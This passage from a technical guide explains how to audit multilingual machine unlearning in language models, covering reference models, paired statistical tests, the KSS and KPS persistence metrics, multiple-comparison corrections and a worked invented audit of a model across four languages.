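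These models had not unlearned anything, so even in an undamaged model, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a fact is missing. Part of the gain may come from better guesses, because the first token rules out most other answers. An unlearning test should therefore give the retain-only model the same hint. How much the hint reveals, like extraction strength, depends on how many tokens the answer has in each script.

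Asking a question in the weak language but requesting the answer in the language in which the model learned the fact can help distinguish trouble with the question from trouble writing the answer. But success on this control doesn't prove that the model understood the question. Every language–script pair in the Tensor met the eligibility rule when only the question changed, even Somali, in which Llama's reading comprehension was no better than chance.

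The author's name may explain the Somali result. A model trained on facts about Elvin Mammadov can recognize his name in a Somali question and give a familiar answer without understanding the rest. To check, the tester can ask two questions about the same author, such as his birthplace and genre, and also try a prompt containing only the name. If the model gives the same answer to both questions, or answers equally well from the name alone, it hasn't understood the question.

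### Comparing the same questions before and after

When the original model's accuracy is low, the tester should compare the two models question by question. Suppose the original model answers 30 of 100 Swahili questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 22. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a difference of 8 points with a standard error of 6.2 points, which could easily be chance.

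The paired results may be clearer:

| | Unlearned model right | Unlearned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 20 | 10 |
| Original model wrong | 2 | 68 |

Only 12 answers changed, and 10 of the changes were losses. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which works best for questions with little random variation. The test treats questions as independent, so the probability it gives is too low when several questions are about the same author.

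A significant loss shows only that unlearning changed something. To find leftover knowledge, the tester has to compare the unlearned model with the retain-only model question by question. Suppose the retain-only model answers 8 of the same questions correctly, including 6 that the unlearned model also gets right. The unlearned model alone then answers 16 questions correctly, and the retain-only model alone answers 2. A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 800 tests. The tester can also examine the 16 facts by hand, although a few of them may be lucky guesses.

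To compare answer likelihoods, the tester subtracts one model's likelihood from the other's for each fact, then averages the differences. The same facts tend to be hard or easy for both models, so the differences usually vary less than the likelihoods themselves.

Testing only the questions that the original model got right overstates forgetting, because some of those answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 34 of 100 four-option questions correctly, 12 from knowledge and 22 by luck. If the tester shuffles the options and asks the same model those 34 questions again, it should get the 12 right plus about a quarter of the 22, or 17 to 18 in all. Its score on those questions would fall by about half without any unlearning.

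The tester can measure this effect directly by running the original model twice, with different option orders or random seeds. The correct answers lost between those two runs are the baseline for those lost after unlearning. Alternatively, the tester can use one wording to choose the facts the original model knows and another to test them.

### Asking more than once

Asking each four-option question with its options in four different orders removes most lucky guesses. A model that guesses independently each time has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four right. Across 400 facts, it would pass about one or two by luck, compared with about 100 if each question were asked only once. A model that always chooses A never gets all four right, because the correct answer changes position between orders.

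A model that guesses from a cue can give the same answer every time a question is repeated. If an Azerbaijani surname leads it to guess Baku, it will pick Baku whatever order the options are in. Consistency therefore rules out chance but doesn't prove recall, so the retain-only model has to answer the same repeated questions for comparison.

For free answers, the tester can draw several replies at a temperature above zero. The useful measure is the share of replies that contain the fact. If a fact counts as known when it appears even once, drawing more replies raises the chance that a guess will count as knowledge. An unlearned model that gives the right name in 5 percent of replies has a 64 percent chance of giving it at least once in 20 replies. A retain-only model that guesses the name 1 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance.

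An attacker may need only one success, so it can still be worth reporting whether the model answers correctly at least once in 20 attempts. The tester then has to publish the number of attempts and give the retain-only model the same number. High temperatures can cause language confusion, especially in weaker languages, so the tester should first use retained facts to check that answers stay readable at the chosen temperature.

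Collecting more replies per question doesn't make up for testing too few facts. Twenty replies to each of 40 questions measure knowledge of those 40 facts better, but they can't show how the model handles the rest of a larger forget set.

### When no retain-only model is available

For facts learned in pretraining, training a retain-only model would mean repeating the pretraining, and it may be unclear which documents to leave out. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) points out that the forget set often covers only part of what people want removed, and that similar information may appear elsewhere in the training data.

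That work separates two goals that need different reference models. For data-level unlearning, the model should behave as if it had never been trained on certain documents. Knowledge-level unlearning requires removing everything the model could have learned or derived from them. Suppose a novelist's birthplace appears in a newspaper article and in a thousand other places. A model retrained without the article would still recall the birthplace, so it would be the right reference for the first goal but useless for the second. A score of R = 0 against that model would mean the unlearned model still recalls the fact as well as it did before unlearning.

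*Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely for language models. It recommends using the strongest reasonable proxy when full retraining is infeasible. Researchers should state which model they use. The table lists some options for multilingual tests, with the errors to expect.

| Substitute for the retain-only model | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
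|---|---|---|
| The chance rate, 1/m | Blind guessing | Ignores cues, so it usually overstates residual knowledge |
| The original model, asked about invented people with similar names | Guesses from names and wording | The model may refuse or behave differently with unfamiliar names |
| The original model, asked about obscure real people of the same kind | Guesses from general knowledge | It may know some of them |
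| An older model from the same family, trained before the event | The score without the fact | It may be weaker in the language |
| The base model, for facts taught by fine-tuning | The score before the facts were added | It hasn't learned the answer style, so its floor may be too low |

The choice of floor can decide the result. Suppose the original model scores 90 percent on four-option questions about the nationalities of real writers, and the unlearned model scores 46 percent. With the chance rate of 25 percent as the floor, R = (46 − 25)/(90 − 25) = 0.32. If the original model gives the expected nationality for 40 percent of invented people with similar names, using that rate as the floor lowers R to (46 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.12. If the floor is an older model's score of 48 percent, R is slightly negative.

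There is no principled way to choose one floor, so the tester should report results for two or three and give the reason for choosing each. A high R under every reasonable floor is good evidence of recall. If R is high only when the floor is the chance rate, the model may just be guessing from names.

When the facts come from pretraining, the tester also has to show that the original model knew them. *PULSE* (2025), a test of unlearning for models that handle images as well as text, uses celebrities on whom the pretrained model performs well. A multilingual test has to select people separately in each language, because a model may know a writer's birthplace in English but not in Swahili. The tester should select people with one set of questions and measure forgetting with another, so that lucky guesses during selection don't later look like forgotten facts.

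## Combining the languages into a verdict

An audit of an unlearned model produces a table of scores, with one row for each route. The person who asked for erasure wants to know whether the facts are gone. Before answering, the tester has to decide which claim to test, because the same scores can confirm one claim and refute another.

### Fixing the claim

CLLPU's two settings correspond to two different claims: removal in every language (the common-goal setting) and removal in one language only (the language-conditioned setting).

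In the language-conditioned setting, the model is supposed to forget the answers only in the source language. Shao and colleagues found that gradient difference lowered forget-set ROUGE-L in the other languages from 0.807 to 0.179. That drop would be desirable if the goal were to remove the facts in every language, but in this setting it counts as damage. The other five methods scored even lower, so none of the six confined forgetting to the source language.

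A request for erasure normally requires the common-goal claim. Nobody can test every language, so the claim should list the languages and routes tested. It also needs a margin, the largest residual access R that still counts as removal. The margin can't be determined statistically, since it depends on how much harm a leak would do. A margin of 0.10 might be acceptable for a novelist's genre but not for a home address. The tester should write down the claim, the languages and the margin before looking at the unlearned model's scores.

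### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Suppose method A leaves R at 0.30 in English, the source language, and at 0.40 in Russian. Method B leaves R at 0.05 in English and 0.30 in Russian. B has the better Russian score only because its engineer trained for longer. Most of A's forgetting carried over to Russian, and with more training A might have left less there than B did.

This is why Skow and colleagues stop each method at the same level of forgetting in the source languages. At each checkpoint they calculate the progress in every source language, which is essentially 1 − R:

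Progress = (p_FT − p_t) / (p_FT − p_O)

Here p_t is the answer likelihood at checkpoint t. Their formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. They keep the first checkpoint with a mean progress of at least 95 percent and a minimum of at least 90 percent. If the original model's likelihood is 0.85 and the retain-only model's is 0.05, progress of 95 percent means a likelihood of 0.09. The minimum matters when there are several source languages. Progress of 99, 97 and 89 percent averages 95, but training continues because one language is below 90.

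The rule has no upper limit, so a method that removes knowledge in large jumps can overshoot the retain-only model by the first checkpoint that qualifies. Frequent checkpoints keep the overshoot small. When Skow and colleagues unlearned in one language, all three methods ended within three points of full removal in that language. RMU removed slightly more than SimNPO in the source language but left more knowledge in the other languages, so differences in stopping point can't explain RMU's weaker transfer.

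CLLPU has no such rule. In its common-goal setting, the source-language forget score is 0.019 for gradient ascent and 0.147 for SimNPO. Their scores in other languages, 0.044 and 0.164, therefore don't show which method's forgetting spreads better.

An audit of a single finished model doesn't compare methods, but it should still report the source-language result first. If R is 0.30 in the source language, residual knowledge in Russian may mean only that the engineer stopped unlearning too early.

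### What an average hides

The average removal on native routes is misleading without two other figures from Skow and colleagues: the share of other languages that reach 90 percent removal, and the access left in the worst language.

| Method | Average removal, native routes | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
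| GradDiff | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

Averaged across languages, GradDiff seems to remove more than 100 percent of the original access, yet its worst language keeps about a quarter of it. This can happen because languages pushed below the retain-only model cancel out languages with leftover knowledge. Suppose R is −0.15 in nine languages and 0.26 in a tenth. The average removal is (9 × 115 + 74) / 10 = 110.9 percent, even though anyone who asks in the tenth language has a fair chance of getting the facts. Setting negative values of R to zero before averaging prevents this cancellation and changes the average leftover from −0.109 to 0.026, but a reader still couldn't tell from that average that R is 0.26 in one language.

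The languages with the worst transfer are mostly low-resource, although Russian and Chinese are also consistently among them. Testing only widely spoken languages would miss many of the weak points, but not all.

The worst result is also usually an overestimate, because it is the highest of many noisy estimates. If 100 languages all have a true R of 0.10 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate will be around 0.23. The tester can check the worst result by questioning the model again in that language with new wordings. Most of any excess due to chance will disappear in the second test, but a real leak will still show up.

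### Forgetting is not symmetric

With gradient difference, Shao and colleagues found a forget-set score of 0.519 in English after unlearning in Bengali, but only 0.009 in Bengali after unlearning in English. One of these results is a failure under either claim: 0.519 is a serious leak if the facts should be gone everywhere, and 0.009 means that the Bengali answers were destroyed too if the facts should be gone only in the source language. The average score for gradient difference outside the source language was 0.14 in the common-goal setting and 0.18 in the other, so a reader couldn't detect a pair this bad from the averages alone.

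The choice of source language can matter as much as the choice of method. Gradient ascent in English or Japanese brought the common-goal score almost to zero in all ten languages, while gradient ascent in Arabic left an average of 0.221 in the other nine. On average, the Arabic run came closest to the retain-only model, which was not trained on these facts and scores 0.208, although Shao and colleagues present the Arabic result as weaker transfer.

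Farashah and colleagues also found an asymmetry between English and Russian. Unlearning in English left the Russian answers at 0.38 times their earlier likelihood, while unlearning in Russian left the English answers at 0.20 times theirs. These are plain ratios, so R would be lower in both directions.

Among the language properties examined as predictors of the spread, differences in sentence structure had the strongest correlation (r between 0.35 and 0.40), followed by differences in the set of speech sounds (0.22 to 0.30). Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation, so sentence structure may help a tester choose which languages to add, but it can't replace testing them.

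In the study by Xiang and colleagues, each model learned the facts in one language. The table shows how many points out of 100 Qwen2.5-7B lost on questions in the language it learned them in.

| Facts learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
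| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in English removed almost half of what the model had learned in German, but unlearning in German removed less than a fifth of what it had learned in English. Facts learned in Chinese survived unlearning in any other language. Xiang and colleagues conclude that transfer is strongest between languages that share both a script and a family, such as English and German. Turkish is an exception, because it shares only a script with English, yet English unlearning removed more from the Turkish model than from the German one. Some estimates are also uncertain. For example, the 16-point loss in English after Turkish unlearning has an interval of plus or minus 13.

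A company that handles every deletion request in English could remove a fact that its model learned from English documents but leave intact one that it learned from Chinese documents. To predict what remains, a tester needs to know which language the model learned a fact in, as well as which language the company used to unlearn it.

### Scores for whole facts

Separate scores for each language don't show whether the same facts survive in all of them. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore treat each fact as one unit that a model can reveal in any language. They propose two measures, and both can use a judge's verdict of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

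The Knowledge Separability Score (KSS) starts with a forgetting score for each fact:

S = 1 − (correct answers across the languages) / (number of languages)

S is 0 for a fact the model gives in every language and 1 for a fact it gives in none. KSS-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen forget-set fact has a higher S than a randomly chosen retained fact, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means that neither set tends to have higher S, and 1 means that the model has forgotten every forget-set fact more thoroughly than any retained one.

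The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) takes the facts that the model fails to give in one base language and measures how many it still gives in another:

ps(base, other) = (facts wrong in the base language but right in the other) / (facts wrong in the base language)

KPS is the average of ps over all the other languages, so lower is better.

Suppose two models each answer questions in English, Russian and Turkish about three facts they were meant to forget. Model A gives fact 1 in all three languages and never gives facts 2 and 3. Model B gives fact 1 only in English, fact 2 only in Russian and fact 3 only in Turkish. Both also give two retained facts in every language and a third in only two languages.

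| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten facts given, in each language | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| KSS-ROC | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| KPS with English as the base | 0 | 0.50 |
| Forgotten facts given in at least one language | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Models A and B have identical scores in each single language. In model A, the forgetting scores (S) are 0, 1 and 1 for the three forgotten facts and 0, 0 and 1/3 for the retained ones. The forgotten fact scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs and ties in two. Counting each tie as half gives 7/9, or 0.78. In model B, every forgotten fact has an S of 2/3 and scores higher than all the retained ones, which gives 1.

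Model B gets a perfect KSS although a user can recover all three facts by changing the language. KPS detects this, because of the facts the model fails to give in English, it gives half in Russian and the other half in Turkish. But KPS is 0 for model A, which gives fact 1 to anybody who asks. A tester therefore needs both measures and should add the count in the last row, which is the easiest to understand for a person who wants a fact erased. As with rewordings, the tester should also compute this count for the retain-only model.

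A second version, KSS-PR, uses the precision-recall curve, so it depends on what share of the facts with the highest S belong to the forget set. Hwang and colleagues invented 200 people with 19 facts each, so a forget set of 1 percent has 38 facts and the retain set has 3,762. Suppose that 5 percent of the retained facts have a higher S than all 38 forgotten ones, and the rest have a lower S. KSS-ROC is then an excellent 0.95. But the 188 facts with the highest S are all retained ones, and forgotten facts make up only 17 percent of the top 226.

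Pruning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by removing parts of the network, had a similar result. Based on the judge's verdicts, the pruned model's KSS-ROC was 0.90, almost the same as NPO's 0.91, but its KSS-PR was 0.08, compared with 0.48 for NPO. Pruning had also damaged many of the retained facts.

The researchers taught and unlearned the facts in eight languages and held out Spanish and Afrikaans for testing. The table gives the persistence scores after NPO.

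| Base language | Forget set | KPS in the other taught languages | KPS in the held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| English | 3% | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Hebrew | 1% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Hebrew | 3% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Average of eight | 1% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average of eight | 3% | 0.37 | 0.12 |

In the 3 percent setting, when the model failed to give a fact in Hebrew, it gave the fact in another taught language 44 percent of the time. After a failure in English, the figure was 17 percent. A wrong answer in English was therefore better evidence of forgetting than one in Hebrew.

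Hwang and colleagues take scores above zero in Spanish and Afrikaans as proof that knowledge persists in those languages. This conclusion is too strong without the same scores for a retain-only model, which would show how many of these answers are guesses. Scoring errors also inflate KPS. If the judge misses a correct Hebrew answer and accepts the English one, the fact counts as forgotten in Hebrew and persistent in English. Such errors are a real risk here because the judge saw machine translations of the answers into English.

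KSS has a different weakness in held-out languages. Its best value there was 0.76, compared with 0.99 in the taught languages. Part of the gap may exist because the model never expressed the facts well in Spanish or Afrikaans, retained ones included, which leaves little to separate. In μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues compare KSS with a retain-only model:

normalized KSS = (KSS of the unlearned model − KSS of the retain-only model) / KSS of the retain-only model

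They treat higher values as better. But a value of zero means the model separates the two sets as well as a model that never learned the facts does, so a clearly positive value may be a sign of suppression.

### TOFU's forget quality

Studies that use TOFU often report *forget quality*, which is a p-value. For each forget-set question, the tester calculates a truth ratio, which is the average likelihood of several wrong answers divided by the likelihood of a reworded correct one. The ratio is low if the model knows the fact. The tester then compares the truth ratios of two models with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each cut-off, the test compares the share of each model's truth ratios that fall below it. It then converts the largest difference between the two shares, D, into a p-value.

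The second of the two models is the retain-only model, although Lizzo and Heck's first paper names the original model. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes the test correctly, and its results fit that description. It reports a forget quality of 2.37 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the base Llama 3 model, apparently the model before unlearning. Comparing the original model with itself would have given 1.

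A low p-value alone doesn't distinguish an untouched model from one that unlearning has ruined. Both differ from the retain-only model, the first because it still contains the facts and the second because it has lost all its knowledge. After gradient ascent, for example, Llama 3 had a p-value of 1.43 × 10⁻²² and a utility of zero.

A high p-value is weak evidence of unlearning when there are few questions, so a researcher could pass the test by using fewer. Suppose an unlearned model still knows 20 percent of the facts perfectly and otherwise behaves like the retain-only model, so that D is about 0.20. With the 40 questions of TOFU's smallest forget set, the p-value is about 0.40, far above the 0.1 that Lizzo and Heck require for success. D would have to exceed about 0.27 for the p-value to fall below 0.1. With 400 questions, a D of 0.20 gives a p-value of about 0.0000002.

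A test for removal should be harder to pass when the sample is small. The tester can calculate a 95 percent interval for R and accept a claim of removal only if the whole interval lies below the margin chosen in advance. With few questions, the interval is wide and the result is "undecided" instead of "removed".

### False alarms in many languages

Suppose a model has forgotten the facts completely, and a tester compares it with the retain-only model in 100 languages. If every p-value below 0.05 counts as a leak, about five languages will seem to leak by chance. If the results were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. They aren't independent, because they come from the same models and the same facts. The expected number of false alarms is still five, but they tend to occur together, so one evaluation may have none and another twenty.

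The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of languages, which for 100 languages gives 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The chance of one or more false alarms is then at most 5 percent, but the correction misses many real leaks.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at position k with 0.05 × k/100. The last p-value below its limit and all those before it count as leaks. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0019 and 0.012, and their limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015, 0.0020 and 0.0025. If no later value meets its limit, the procedure flags four languages, while Bonferroni flags two. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the flagged languages should be false alarms, provided the results are independent or tend to rise and fall together. The procedure suits a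 first pass, after which the tester checks the flagged languages with new probes. Bonferroni is better for a report in which the tester accuses a developer of leaving data in a particular language.

Both corrections make leaks harder to find, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason to add languages. The margin test avoids this problem because it needs no correction when the claim is removal in every language and each language has to pass on its own. The claim is wrongly accepted only if a language that leaks passes the test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time (2.5 percent with a two-sided 95 percent interval).

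If every language must pass, a good model may fail. When each of 100 independent tests has a 90 percent chance of passing a clean language, the chance that all 100 clean languages pass is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Testing 100 languages therefore requires many more probes per language or a more modest claim, such as removal in at least 95 of them.

### Silence is not removal

Even a model that passes in every language may still contain the facts. Xiang and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, by changing its internal activations while it answered. They also made the original model unlearn a different group of authors and recorded how its activations changed on English questions about them. The average change in each layer gave a direction that represents unlearning in general and contains no answers about the forget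 set.

Subtracting this direction from the unlearned model's activations recovered about half of the lost score for Qwen2.5-7B and about 90 percent for Gemma2-9B. Random directions of the same size helped much less. Although the direction came from English questions, it also restored answers in the other four languages, particularly in Chinese for Qwen. Unlearning had mostly kept these models from outputting answers they still stored.

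The figures of 50 and 90 percent are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention on the forget set itself. Part of the gain could also be guessing, which could be measured by applying the same intervention to the retain-only model. The method has limited use as an attack, because calculating the direction requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can ask it for the facts directly. But the results are strong evidence against the claim that the facts are no longer in the weights.

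In their second paper, Lizzo and Heck distinguish behavioral forgetting, in which a model fails to give the facts on a particular test, from inaccessibility, in which no method in a stated range can recover them. They propose three levels of testing. The lowest uses the original questions, the middle one adds translations, other scripts and rewordings, and the highest adds deliberate attacks, including further training. They concede that broad testing takes a lot of resources, but argue that a less demanding test supports only a narrower claim.

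In their own results, a change of script was enough to turn a pass into a fail. After English unlearning with their method, Llama 3 passed the p-value test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Devanagari. The tests in this guide reach the middle level at most, so a verdict based on them should be that the model no longer gives the facts in answer to certain kinds of questions, not that the facts have been deleted.

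### An invented audit in four languages

Suppose a company fine-tuned a model on English and Russian documents about 20 authors, including Elvin Mammadov, and then unlearned the facts in English. The company claims the facts are removed in English, Russian, Azerbaijani and Swahili. The margin for R is 0.10. A route is testable if it meets the eligibility minimums (0.10 for the original model, with a gap of 0.05) and the model still gives most of the retained facts. For any language that fails, the tester has planned a second route with answers in English.

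The figures below are invented. Each score is an average answer likelihood with a standard error of 0.010, and the errors are treated as independent.

| Question → answer | Original | Retain-only | Unlearned | Retained facts, before → after | R (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.06) |
| Russian → Russian | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.79 → 0.71 | 0.24 (0.21 to 0.27) |
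| Azerbaijani → Azerbaijani | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.27 | 0.09 (−0.03 to 0.20) |
| Swahili → Swahili | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.08 | not measurable |
| Swahili → English | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.09) |

English passes because its whole interval is below the margin of 0.10. Progress in English is 97 percent, so the engineer didn't stop too early. Russian fails because its whole interval is above the margin. Azerbaijani is undecided because its estimate of 0.09 is below the margin, but its interval extends to 0.20.

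The Swahili route shows no leftover knowledge, but this is weak evidence of removal because the original model rarely gave the facts in Swahili either. If a tester counts the Swahili R as zero, the average R over the four native routes is 0.09, and the company could advertise 91 percent removal.

A fluent reader also grades free answers to 400 questions in English and Russian. The unlearned model fails 392 questions in English but answers 71 of those correctly in Russian, so its persistence score from English to Russian is 0.18. The retain-only model scores 0.03, so most of the 71 facts are real leftovers. The tester can list them by author, and Elvin Mammadov's name is among them.

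The tester could word the verdict like this:

> The model does not meet the claim that the facts were removed in all four languages. In English, its answers are within the agreed margin of a model that never learned the facts. In Russian, about a quarter of the original access remains, and the model still gives some authors' full names. The Azerbaijani result is undecided, because up to a fifth of the original access may remain, or none. Removal cannot be tested for answers in Swahili, because the model could hardly give these facts in Swahili before unlearning. When the model answers Swahili questions in English, its answers are within the margin. The audit did not cover other languages, further training or changes to the model's internal activations.

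If the company had promised to remove the facts only in English, the Russian row would instead count against it because the unlearning removed too much. The likelihood in Russian fell from 0.80 to 0.23 when it should not have changed.

If the goal is removal in all four languages, the obvious fix is to unlearn in Russian as well. Lizzo and Heck found that unlearning in several languages at once improved forgetting in every language they held out. However, Skow and colleagues report that unlearning in all languages did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in other languages. The company should therefore add only Russian first, then repeat the audit with new wordings and the same margin.
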